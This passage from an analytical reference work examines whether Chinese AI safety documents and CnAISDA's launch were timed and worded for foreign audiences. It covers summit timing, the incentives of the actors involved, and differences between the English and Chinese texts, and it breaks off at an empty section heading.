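CnAISDA's launch is the clearest case of a release timed for a summit. The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute had already circulated in China for months. Singer and colleagues found that several Chinese panellists spoke in favour of one at a Beijing conference in June 2024. In September, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations with the Chinese network's name on it. Meanwhile, groups in Beijing and Shanghai were making rival bids to become the national institute, and there was no official announcement.

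In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten founding members, though individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. DigiChina could not establish why China was not a member. Chinese officials may have been slow to set up an institute, the organisers may have preferred like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared the embarrassment of creating an institute that was then not invited.

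By 6 February 2025 the association had an English-only website and was on the official list of side events for the Paris summit. The launch was on 11 February, the summit's second day.

It is hard to imagine that the founders would have launched the association in Paris that week if the summit had been in another city or another month. The summit might also have served as a deadline. Institutions that cannot agree on who should lead often settle the matter when an outside date forces them to, and France and India both announced their own institutes in the month before the summit. A deadline might explain why the founders finished in February, but they could still have held the launch at Tsinghua University, the association's listed address, instead of in France.

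*China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organisers' own account, published by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, reports more than 60 experts, over 150 on-site registrations and more than 140,000 online viewers. The speakers included Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Duncan Cass-Beggs of a Canadian think tank. Although the launch took place abroad, some of the viewers were probably in China, because Weibo, Sohu and iFeng carried it live, as did CGTN, the state broadcaster's foreign service.

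The government itself was more reserved. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who attended the summit as Xi's special representative, far outranked the vice minister China had sent to Bletchley. But scholars presented CnAISDA, and Concordia AI was still waiting for a government representative to endorse it publicly. Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose writer attended several side events, described the official delegation as low-key. Beijing could have had Zhang announce CnAISDA if it had wanted as many foreigners as possible to notice it.

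Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul Commitments just before the same summit. The timing was well suited to sending a signal, but their joining got almost no publicity. According to Geopolitechs, the organisers updated the list of signatories on a website without announcing it. The American companies NVIDIA and Magic joined in the same way, so the lack of publicity was probably the organisers' choice.

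### Shanghai in July

WAIC is harder to classify because it is a Chinese trade event that has also been a diplomatic one since 2024, with "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance" in its title. That year China held a ministerial roundtable there with more than 30 countries, but safety and governance still made up only 15 of the conference's 107 forums. A Chinese body with something to announce about AI would probably consider WAIC whether it wanted to reach foreign ministers or Chinese engineers.

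The choice of session is therefore more useful evidence of timing than the choice of conference. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) describes "several global initiatives" unveiled at the opening ceremony on 26 July 2025, including a new centre for global AI governance. The conference published the Action Plan the same day, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had the full English text online by 23:55, according to the time stamp on its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). A translation of that length was almost certainly ready in advance.

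CAICT presented the 2025 Commitments Framework that afternoon, at a session hosted by CnAISDA. Four winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, attended, and three of them, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson, had come from abroad. CAICT said in a notice carried by the security news site Secrss (2025) that the foreign experts present highly praised China's work on voluntary pledges.

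CAICT could have released the revised pledge at a domestic industry event. AIIA held 223 industry events in 2025, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that follows standards work in China. In February 2026, AIIA presented new safety products, including version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, at its own plenary in Beijing to more than 300 delegates from member organisations and related sectors. CAICT's choice of a session full of foreign scientists suggests that it wanted them to see the revised pledge, though officials from Shanghai and from the planning ministry's innovation centre also attended.

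The diplomatic side of the conference grew in 2026. On 16 July, the day before the opening, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi gave the opening speech. CCTV News' *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026) lists the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general among the guests. The planning ministry released its action plan during the conference. A separate plan on AI ethics, reported in Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), also came out then under the industry ministry's guidance.

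Of the twelve documents in the record, only CnAISDA's was first presented at an AI summit hosted by another country. Since then, Chinese issuers have mostly presented documents meant for foreigners at home, when foreigners were visiting Shanghai.

### Cybersecurity Week

TC260's frameworks are the main evidence against the idea that Chinese safety documents are timed for international summits. The committee released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024 at the main forum of Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). It released version 2.0 at the same forum in Kunming on 15 September 2025, as Jiang reported. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026.

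For three years, TC260 kept its releases to Cybersecurity Week, a national campaign that moves from one Chinese city to another. Version 1.0 came out 72 days before the San Francisco meeting, and version 2.0 came out 154 days before the New Delhi summit. If TC260 had been writing mainly for summit delegates, it could have held version 2.0 until the New Delhi summit in February or released it early, in July, for WAIC.

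The Third Plenum probably explains the framework's prominence better than it explains the release date. Version 1.0 appeared less than two months after the plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety, but TC260 would have needed to start drafting well before the plenum ended.

A document released at a domestic venue can still be meant for foreign readers. The European project mentioned above also circulated SAC/TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), with a note that the committee itself had supplied the English text. In its news release on version 2.0, the Cyberspace Administration said the new version would support cooperation on AI safety "under multilateral mechanisms". TC260 clearly wanted foreigners to be able to read the frameworks, but it didn't arrange the release around them.

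### Could the dates be a coincidence?

A calculation can show how surprising the dates are. All twelve documents came out in the 1,096 days from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2026. Five AI summits or official meetings took place outside China in that time: Bletchley, Seoul, San Francisco, Paris and New Delhi. Suppose a release counts as "near" a meeting if it falls in the 30 days before the opening or on the first two days. Each meeting then has a 32-day window, and the windows do not overlap.

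5 × 32 = 160 days, and 160 ÷ 1,096 = 14.6%

A document released on a random day would therefore have a 14.6% chance of landing near a foreign meeting.

Three of the twelve documents belong to WAIC 2025 and count as one release, which leaves ten release dates. Three of the ten fall within a summit window: the Initiative (14 days before the Bletchley summit), CnAISDA's launch (during the Paris summit) and Shanghai AI Laboratory's technical report (one day before the New Delhi summit). The 2024 Commitments fall 18 days outside a window.

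If each date is random, the chance that exactly *k* of the ten fall in a window is

C(10, *k*) × 0.146^*k* × 0.854^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* dates out of ten. This gives 20.6% for no hits, 35.3% for one and 27.1% for two. The remaining 17% is the chance of three or more. In other words, Chinese bodies that paid no attention to foreign summits would produce a record at least this suggestive about one time in six.

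The result depends on several choices, so it is worth trying some others.

| Calendar | Days before each meeting that count as near | Share of all days covered | Release dates that count | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five meetings abroad | 30 | 15% | 3 of 10 | 17% |
| Five meetings abroad | 60 | 26% | 4 of 10 | 24% |
| Five meetings abroad and three WAICs | 30 | 23% | 5 of 10 | 6% |
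| Three Cybersecurity Weeks | 0 (only the week itself) | 2% | 3 of 10 | Under 0.1% |

Widening the window to 60 days brings in the 2024 Commitments, but it also covers so many more days that the result becomes less surprising. Adding WAIC makes the result more surprising, with a 6% probability of it arising by chance. (Treating all twelve documents as independent would reduce this to 1%, which shows how much the three linked releases of July 2025 can distort the answer.) But China runs WAIC and uses it for announcements, so Chinese announcements there are weak evidence of deference to a foreign timetable.

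Cybersecurity Week gives by far the smallest number, but this is limited evidence because one decision to make the framework an annual September release could explain all three dates. If those dates are counted as one too, the meetings abroad have three hits out of eight, and the chance falls from 17% to 10%.

The technical report of February 2026 is a doubtful hit. Shanghai AI Laboratory published it as a research paper, with no obvious connection to the summit in New Delhi. The Lunar New Year on 17 February may explain the timing, since researchers often try to finish their work before the holiday. Without this report there would be two hits out of ten, which would happen by chance 44% of the time.

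Being close to a summit is weak evidence that an event was timed for it. AIIA's plenary took place 13 days before the New Delhi summit, well inside the window, but was a members' meeting about manufacturing, chips and industry self-regulation. The White House also released its AI plan a few days before WAIC 2025 (ANSI, *China announces action plan for global AI governance*, 2025), but a presidential order had set the deadline six months earlier.

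Foreign analysts are more likely to translate and discuss a document if it appears around a summit, so a list based partly on their work may include too many documents from those periods. But with only ten dates, the test could easily miss a modest habit of publishing before summits, if Chinese officials have one.

### Do Western governments and companies do the same?

Western governments openly time AI announcements for summits. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, and Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the summit. Some AI companies also agreed there to let the British institute test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The British government announced the Seoul Commitments on the opening day of the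 next summit, according to AFP's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024).

More AI safety documents than usual came out in the weeks before the Paris summit. The full International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, appeared on 29 January 2025. Meta published a safety framework on 3 February, and Google DeepMind updated its own the next day.

Foreign institutes also launch things at summits. When a Chinese institute does so, the timing suggests that it wants to be noticed, but not that its concern about AI is less genuine than theirs.

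Many of the Western releases met a summit deadline. Governments at Bletchley had commissioned the scientific report, and the Seoul signatories had promised to have their frameworks ready for Paris. Most Chinese issuers had no such obligation. TC260, CAICT and the founders of CnAISDA could publish whenever they liked, so when they did choose a summit, their timing is slightly better evidence of intent than Meta's.

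## Who would be sending the signal, and what would they gain?

The leaders who back a project, the professors who run it, and a company that signs a pledge may all want different things, so naming "China" as the sender doesn't explain much about a document. CnAISDA is the best case for telling these motives apart, because its stated purpose is to deal with foreigners.

Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, described the association at its Paris launch as "representing the Chinese side in dialogues and collaboration" with foreign AI safety institutes. According to his institute, Xue said the event was meant both to explain China's approach and to learn about other countries' approaches. Representing China can include listening, so the stated role doesn't show whether the association mainly wants to change what foreign institutes believe about China.

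### A network without its own staff

Tsinghua is the central institution among the eight founders, and three of the people most closely involved work there. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Andrew Yao is the country's only Turing Award winner. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, did most of the public explaining, although the association's website did not list her.

In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no staff, research teams or budget of the association's own. They reported much the same in AI Frontiers that October. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes a "loose network" with no secretariat or executive body. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice launch a cyberattack, and studies how developers could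 argue rigorously that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

CnAISDA shares its work among existing organisations, but this is weak evidence that it is just for show, because governments with different aims can choose a similar structure. Canada, France and India did the same with their institutes, and few people would infer from this that France set up its institute to impress foreigners.

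The government also had a domestic reason to choose a network, which spared it from picking a winner among the rival bids from Beijing and Shanghai. DigiChina noticed that the list of members still left out the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a similarly named Shanghai group, though Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing institute, takes part through the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Geopolitechs suspected that Chinese institutions had no agreed leader on AI safety and that the government had not settled on an approach. A network would suit an undecided government, which could later strengthen the network or let it fade without closing an agency.

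The membership of the China Center for Information Industry Development is hard to explain as signalling to foreign audiences, since an organiser thinking only of British or American scientists would have had little reason to include it. Singer and colleagues called it the most surprising member because it had played only a small part in international AI policy. They suggested that it might provide administrative support, as it does for the semiconductor industry's association, or speak for industrial development among members who care more about safety.

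The lack of a testing function is stronger evidence that the association is aimed at foreign audiences. After the Third Plenum's call for AI oversight, many observers expected an institute that would test advanced models domestically. CnAISDA was "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system", in the words of the AI Frontiers commentary. Its loose structure doesn't explain the lack of testing, because a network can divide that work among its members. CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence were already testing models for risks that ranged from politically unwelcome output to advice on making dangerous chemicals, so the founders could have made testing a joint project from the start.

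### What the Carnegie study found

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. They judged that the government probably gave its backing mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions of AI. The founders, by contrast, seemed sincerely worried about catastrophic risks and wanted common international standards to reduce them.

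The judgement about the government is an inference from its behaviour. The government gave the association a role abroad and no visible powers at home, while the leadership's immediate priority was economic growth. But some evidence points the other way. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Leaders who wanted only a place at foreign meetings would not have needed to call for domestic emergency systems. Foreigners could read the summary too, but study sessions clearly show Chinese officials what the leadership cares about.

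The founders' interviews are not very strong evidence, since anyone launching a safety institute has a reason to sound worried when talking to American researchers. Their earlier work is stronger evidence. In 2019, Fu led the drafting of AI principles that included making AI safe and controllable. Xue chaired the advisory body under the science ministry that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including that AI should always remain under human control. Both texts appeared at least two years before any country had an AI safety institute, so the founders can't have adopted these views to join the institutes' network.

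Yao gave a much blunter warning at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, saying that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". The audience included foreigners, so the speech is less useful for telling whether he was sincere or signalling, though such a warning would be an odd way to reassure them about Chinese AI.

If the founders do fear losing control of AI, they have good reason to talk to foreign institutes, because the first system to escape might come from an American company.

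### What China's leaders could gain

China's leaders stood to gain a place in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had started without them. Geopolitechs reports that the Chinese delegation in Paris saw the network as an American effort to standardise AI model testing within the West and exclude China. On this view, membership would offer China more than prestige, because the countries that write the common tests will influence how the rest of the world judges Chinese models.

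A loosely organised association was a low-risk way to ask for that place, because if foreign institutes had ignored it, Beijing could have treated it as a project of some university professors. Fu wrote in the South China Morning Post in February 2025 that the association had government support, and Tsinghua said the same in its account of the launch. Huo Fupeng of the planning ministry officially confirmed that support only in July, at the association's own session in Shanghai, as Concordia AI reported.

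Huo's statement was useful to the foreign scientists in the hall, who would want to know whether their counterpart could speak for anyone in government. It was also useful to Chinese institutions deciding how seriously to take the association. A month earlier, Singer and colleagues had suggested that the planning ministry might be the association's backer. Huo's appearance makes that more likely, although he credited only "the government".

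In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a speaker involved in the Biden administration's diplomacy with China on AI safety recalled that Beijing at first gave the topic "a cold shoulder", partly because of American export controls. By this account, Beijing's attitude changed when it realised that other countries wanted the two strongest AI powers to show leadership, and that doing so had little downside. This is an American negotiator's impression, not a record of internal Chinese discussions. If it is accurate, Beijing had little to lose by talking about safety, so the talk is weak evidence of sincerity, although it may still have been sincere.

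### What the experts, CAICT and the companies could gain

The experts could use foreign recognition to gain standing at home. Academics often bring policy ideas to Chinese officials, and an academic whom foreign institutes want to meet is more useful to a government that wants to join their discussions. Singer and colleagues argue that Chinese scientists helped make AI safety a respectable policy subject in China by taking part in the Bletchley summit and in a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. They expected the association's influence to come mostly through its members, who had gained political capital from the launch.

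An expert might write an initiative for foreigners to get a hearing in Beijing. Even people who knew the expert's motives perfectly could then disagree about which audience was the main one.

CAICT had a narrower interest. It may have wanted a bigger role for itself, though this is only an inference from its position. It already organised the industry's safety pledge and tested models, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had strong technical staff, and Zeng's institute in Beijing could also do this work. Releasing the revised pledge under CnAISDA's name in 2025 gave CAICT a national platform and an international audience for something it had largely produced itself. CAICT also had a professional reason to want foreign acceptance of Chinese methods, because its vice president, Wei Liang, was vice chair of a study group at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical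 standards. But CAICT had published a framework on AI security in 2018, long before there was a network of safety institutes to join, so its interest in the subject didn't begin with foreign attention.

The companies' motives are more commercial. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, collects visitors' impressions of that year's conference in Shanghai. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, learned that running text models and general assistants for Chinese customers brought in little revenue, while foreign demand had become the main source of growth. The request he heard most often was for the United States to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists. A reputation for safety might help the companies sell abroad and get off those lists.

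However, Graylin also found that the leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules, not as a research priority of their own. That suggests they are thinking more about their regulator than about their foreign customers. Foreign revenue in 2026 also can't explain why 17 companies signed a pledge in December 2024, unless they already expected that revenue.

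Companies could also benefit from CnAISDA without belonging to it. In the same newspaper article, Fu argued that open-source models, in which Chinese developers are strong, make problems easier to detect because anyone can inspect them. She was responding to Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing very capable models openly could lead to catastrophe. Her argument may well be sincere, but it also suits developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

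### Who is supposed to receive the message?

"Foreign audience" covers readers who want different things from China, as the table shows.

| Receiver | What it could offer | What would probably impress it | The Chinese effort that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institutes | Joint tests, shared methods, a place in their network | Good technical work and a counterpart with state backing | CnAISDA |
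| Western governments | Looser export controls, agreements on common dangers | Restraint that they can verify | Talks between governments |
| Developing countries | Diplomatic support, members for new organisations | Training, computing power, affordable models | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) |
| Foreign buyers | Revenue | Reliable products that meet local rules | Company pledges and open models |

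CnAISDA's Paris initiative addressed at least two foreign audiences, safety institutes and developing countries. It proposed early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might threaten human existence, which is the kind of work safety institutes do. It also urged leading AI countries to help developing ones with infrastructure and safety testing.

WAICO is aimed more directly at developing countries. Its founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), and Graylin observed that no major Western democracy had joined. China also promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. In September 2026, its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, invited more states to join WAICO. Xinhua reported that Fu told the Security Council AI should not become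 a game for rich countries and rich people, and criticised exclusive technology blocs. This message might win support in developing countries without persuading British safety researchers.

Western readers disagree about what the signals mean. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation that warns of extinction from AI, included CnAISDA in a list of evidence that China wants to coordinate. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates the association's founding to June 2025, four months after the actual launch. The Carnegie study, which the memo cites for the association's leadership, came out that June. MIRI may therefore have learned about CnAISDA from American scholars instead of from the launch, in which case the signal still reached it, but indirectly. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, takes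 the opposite view, that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls.

Graylin thinks sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong to dismiss cooperation because of them. A shared vocabulary for AI accidents, or safety tests that both countries recognise, could give each side a new way to check the other, even if China proposed them for selfish reasons. This argument is useful to Western governments, which can judge a test by whether it works, but it doesn't help much in deciding whom a Chinese document was written for.

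CnAISDA gave foreigners a convenient single point of contact, but foreign institutes already had some contact with Chinese ones. Britain's institute had approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on attacking models to find their weaknesses. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an earlier survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found that the same academy was closely involved in meetings between Chinese and Western scientists on AI risk.

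If CnAISDA's backers hoped for quick goodwill from Washington, they did not get it. In March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the United States put the Beijing academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations named there. The listing makes technical cooperation with the academy legally risky, though it does not forbid conversation.

### What has CnAISDA done since Paris?

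The association's next major public event was a three-hour plenary on development and safety, which it organised at the World AI Conference in July 2025. It was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus on AI safety. The state broadcaster streamed it for an English-speaking audience (CGTN, *Live*, 2025). Some of the content would have mattered to Chinese listeners too. Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The warning was notable because CAICT helps write China's technical standards.

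CnAISDA was much less visible at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Tsinghua's governance institute sent one researcher with the Chinese delegation, who also attended a meeting on the science of frontier AI safety. The institute's report, I-AIIG (2026), does not mention the association. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* contrasts the small Chinese presence with the visible launch in Paris and suggests that the Chinese New Year holiday may have been one reason. Another may have been that a safety association had less to gain by appearing, since the summit concentrated on the uses of AI and its final declaration did not refer to the most advanced systems.

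Governments also began to talk directly. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two presidents agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, ending a two-year gap, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In September they also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next round of talks due in November, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Beijing no longer needs an association of institutes like CnAISDA to send Washington messages about AI, though CnAISDA may still be useful for technical discussions that officials can't easily hold themselves, and for reaching other countries.

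The association's workshop at the Shanghai conference on 18 July 2026 was of this kind. The Institute for AI International Governance reports that more than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his team's work on automated safety tests and warned of misuse, loss of control over systems that work for long periods, and the erosion of people's ability to think. Participants then discussed how countries might recognise each other's safety standards and what safety institutes should do.

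The workshop was private, whereas anyone could watch the Paris launch online. A private meeting is a poor way to improve a country's public image, but it can influence the officials who attend, and it suits specialists who want to compare methods. The association had foreign guests at the workshop, so it was clearly still trying to reach a foreign audience.

It also promised to advance research on testing and promote safety standards, but neither task gives it authority over Chinese companies. The internet regulator still decides which chatbots can be released to the public. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, argued that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because Beijing was spreading the work across laboratories, universities and standards bodies. But Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most technically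 capable of these institutions, could legally demand to test another company's model before release.

Some of the people behind CnAISDA have gained domestic roles. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, became chair of a domestic standards group that first met on 31 March 2026, with Wei Kai of CAICT as one of the vice chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. CnAISDA's website had listed both among its leaders. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for work on anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's test results. His appointment is consistent with experts turning international recognition into influence at home. But it is weak evidence that he got the job because of CnAISDA, since the head of a state-backed laboratory that tests AI models was a natural choice anyway.

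The government's domestic plans have advanced without an obvious role for CnAISDA. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks to be created quickly. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the planning ministry announced faster work on AI legislation and on safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, with companies expected to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. 凤凰网's account of the announcement mentions no role for CnAISDA, although an official from the same ministry vouched for the association in 2025. If the new law creates a national testing body, several of CnAISDA's members would be strong candidates to run it.

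## Do the English and Chinese versions say the same thing?

The two versions mostly say the same thing. The English and Chinese texts of the 2025 Commitments Framework contain the same seven promises, and both versions of CnAISDA's Paris initiative make the same six proposals. The versions differ in single words and phrases, but a few of these differences are evidence of whose opinion the issuers cared about.

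The literal translations below, and the comparisons based on them, are this reference's own interpretations unless attributed to a named author. The translations follow the Chinese closely, even where the result sounds awkward, so that additions in the official English are easy to see.

### The pledge of July 2025

安全内参 printed each Chinese paragraph with its official English version underneath. The table lists the main differences.

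| Part of the text | Chinese | Literal translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 各种风险挑战 | all kinds of risks and challenges | "risks and complex challenges" |
| Preamble | 获得社会信任的关键要素 | a key element in gaining the trust of society | "a critical foundation for gaining the trust of the international community" |
| Preamble | 接受社会各界监督 | accept supervision by all parts of society | "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders" |
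| Commitment 2 | 进行红队测试 | carry out red-team testing | "rigorously test AI models" |
| Commitment 5 | 公开披露模型的功能 | publicly disclose the model's functions | "Provide clear information about the model's capabilities" |
| Commitment 6 | 社会面临的挑战 | challenges that society faces | "pressing challenges faced by society" |
| Commitment 7 | 助力弥合智能鸿沟 | help to bridge the intelligence divide | "with a focus on bridging the global intelligence divide" |

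The line about trust matters most because it names the people whose trust the signatories want. A Chinese reader would probably take 社会 (*shehui*, "society") to mean the public at home. The drafters did not use 国际社会, the standard Chinese term for "international community", which CnAISDA's Paris initiative uses three times. The translators knew that *shehui* ordinarily means "society", because they translated it that way in Commitment 6.

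The English version of the 2024 Commitments already referred to a global audience. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) reproduces a preamble in which self-discipline is key to earning "the trust of the global community". AGORA's copy is only in English, so it does not show whether the Chinese version already differed. If the Chinese original also had "society", the mismatch remained after a revision, and CAICT was at least content with it. If the original had "global", somebody changed the Chinese text in 2025 to address domestic readers and left the English text addressed to foreign ones. That would be stronger evidence that CAICT was adjusting its message to each audience.

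The difference could be a simple slip, but comparing the two English versions makes that look a little less likely. Between 2024 and 2025, an editor changed "user-uploaded database" to "user-uploaded knowledge base" and "potential risks" to "potential risk scenarios", which brought the English closer to the present Chinese text. Someone also changed "global community" to "international community", so at least one person looked at that phrase again and kept its foreign sense.

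A more ordinary explanation is that each version addresses its own readers. A company might well ask Chinese readers for the trust of society and English readers for the trust of the world. In that case the English phrase shows that CAICT had the English version prepared for foreigners, which few people would doubt, but not that CAICT wrote the pledge for them. Chinese readers could also learn about the international aim from CAICT's Chinese notice, printed above the pledge, which presented the framework as a sign that Chinese industry wanted to work closely with all parties around the world.

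The word "global" in the English version of Commitment 7 changes the meaning of "intelligence divide". In Chinese, the phrase comes at the end of a sentence about popular science, skills training and AI literacy, so a reader could take it to mean the gap between Chinese people who can use AI and those who cannot. In English it becomes a gap between countries, a familiar theme of Chinese diplomacy. However, the heading of Commitment 7 is about international cooperation in both languages, so the translators may only have spelled out what the drafters meant.

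None of these differences gives a company an extra duty in English. The Chinese version of Commitment 5 is slightly stricter, because it says "publicly disclose" where the English says "provide clear information", which a company could more easily do privately. The lack of any English-only promise is slight evidence against the commitments being a signal to foreign audiences.

Chinese readers could also compare the two texts. 安全内参 printed them together, using a copy from CAICT's own channel, and so did the technology news site IT之家 four days after the release, in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). CAICT would probably not have published both versions side by side if it had wanted to tell foreigners something it was hiding from Chinese readers.

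### CnAISDA's two names

The China AI Safety and Development Association's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, drops "research", and replaces "network" with "association".

Singer and colleagues suggested that the change of order may have been strategic, because the founders wanted to emphasise safety to international audiences while keeping development as the main focus at home. They also noted that Fu Ying's English newspaper article called the body a "Network" instead of an "Association". The founders may have hesitated between a faithful translation and a name that nobody would confuse with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

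The part of this reading about foreign audiences is stronger, because a more literal English name was already in use. Zeng Yi's slide at the United Nations used "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", with development first. DigiChina also found an older website, archived in September 2024, that translated the same Chinese name as "China AI Development and Safety Network". Nobody has established who ran that site, but the founders of CnAISDA evidently could have kept development first and still had a natural English name.

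However, they had a practical reason to do so. The foreign bodies they hoped to work with were called AI safety institutes, and a name beginning "China AI Safety" is easier to recognise in a list of summit side events. They still chose the name for foreign readers, but helping people find the right counterpart is a more modest aim than exaggerating how worried China is about AI.

The part about domestic priorities is weaker, because official Chinese normally puts development first, even when the writer claims to value development and *anquan* equally. The foreign ministry's Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative refers to 发展和安全并重, "giving equal weight to development and *anquan*". DigiChina points out that balancing the two is one of Xi Jinping's core messages. A Chinese institution would therefore have attracted attention by putting safety first. China's leaders may well care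 more about development, as Singer and colleagues argue on other grounds, but the word order in the Chinese name adds very little evidence.

Fu also explained the body's role to Chinese readers. CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), an account from the Tsinghua centre that she heads, reports that someone in Paris asked her why China had no AI safety institute. She replied that China had set up this network as the equivalent of one. The centre used the Chinese name, which puts development first, so its readers learned that the "development and safety" network was China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. Fu said the founders had chosen a network over a single institute so that everyone could take part, share information and join international dialogues. Readers who see only the English word "association" miss some of that explanation.

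### The Paris initiative

CnAISDA shared a document in Paris that included both versions of its initiative. Singer and colleagues reproduced them in an appendix.

| Chinese | Literal translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 带来新机遇 | brings new opportunities | "bringing tremendous opportunities" |
| 人工智能发展和安全治理 | AI development and safety governance | "AI safety and governance" |
| 充分了解 | fully understands | "keeps abreast of" |
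| 制作与传播虚假信息 | making and spreading false information | "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" |
| 重大风险 | major risks | "substantial AI risks" |
| 灾难性或生存性风险 | catastrophic or existential risks | "catastrophic or existential risks" |
| 进行预警 | give early warning | "set early warning thresholds" |
| 风险识别和测试评估专家组 | expert group for risk identification, testing and evaluation | "expert panels for global AI risk identification and assessment" |
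| 发展中国家 | developing countries | "AI-developing nations" |

The most substantial difference is over early warning. The English version refers to a threshold, which is a level fixed in advance, such as a score on a test of virus-engineering knowledge above which a developer must alert the authorities. "Giving early warning", the phrase in the Chinese version, could mean the same thing, but it could also mean that a worried scientist writes to a ministry. The English is therefore more definite and closer to the Seoul Commitments.

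The Chinese version does imply what the English version states explicitly. The same sentence calls for scientific consensus on "red lines" (红线), and it would be hard to warn people that a system was approaching one without some idea of how close was too close.

The early-warning sentence is also the best evidence against deliberate tailoring, because both versions refer to AI systems that could bring catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. An organisation that wanted to raise human extinction only with foreigners would presumably have softened those words in Chinese. The heading of that proposal is actually a little stronger in Chinese, which uses 重大 ("major" or "grave") where the English has "substantial".

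Both versions also call for the means to stop people from distributing and running dangerous models. This is an awkward proposal for a Chinese body, because China's leading developers release many of their models for anyone to download. The Chinese version states it just as clearly, and also calls for the international community to "fully understand" the most advanced systems, not merely keep abreast of them.

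CnAISDA distributed the Chinese text at an event in Paris, where some of the readers were Chinese delegates and scholars who already knew the foreign debate. The text shows that the founders were willing to put these ideas into Chinese, but not that they expected many people in China to read them.

The second row of the table resembles the change in the association's name. The Chinese version refers to countries' willingness to cooperate on AI development as well as safety governance, and the English omits development. This gives some support to Singer and colleagues' view that the founders emphasised safety more in English. But in the last proposal, the English omits safety. The Chinese version calls on leading countries to help developing ones improve their "AI *safety* governance capability", while the English has only "AI governance capabilities".

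It is also unclear which version came first. The association had an English-only website and was preparing for an event in France, so its members may have drafted parts of the initiative in English. If so, "thresholds" and "manipulation of public opinion" were dropped from the Chinese rather than added to the English. The drafters may have been careful about what they said in Chinese, or a translator may just have been in a hurry.

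### Could ordinary translation explain the differences?

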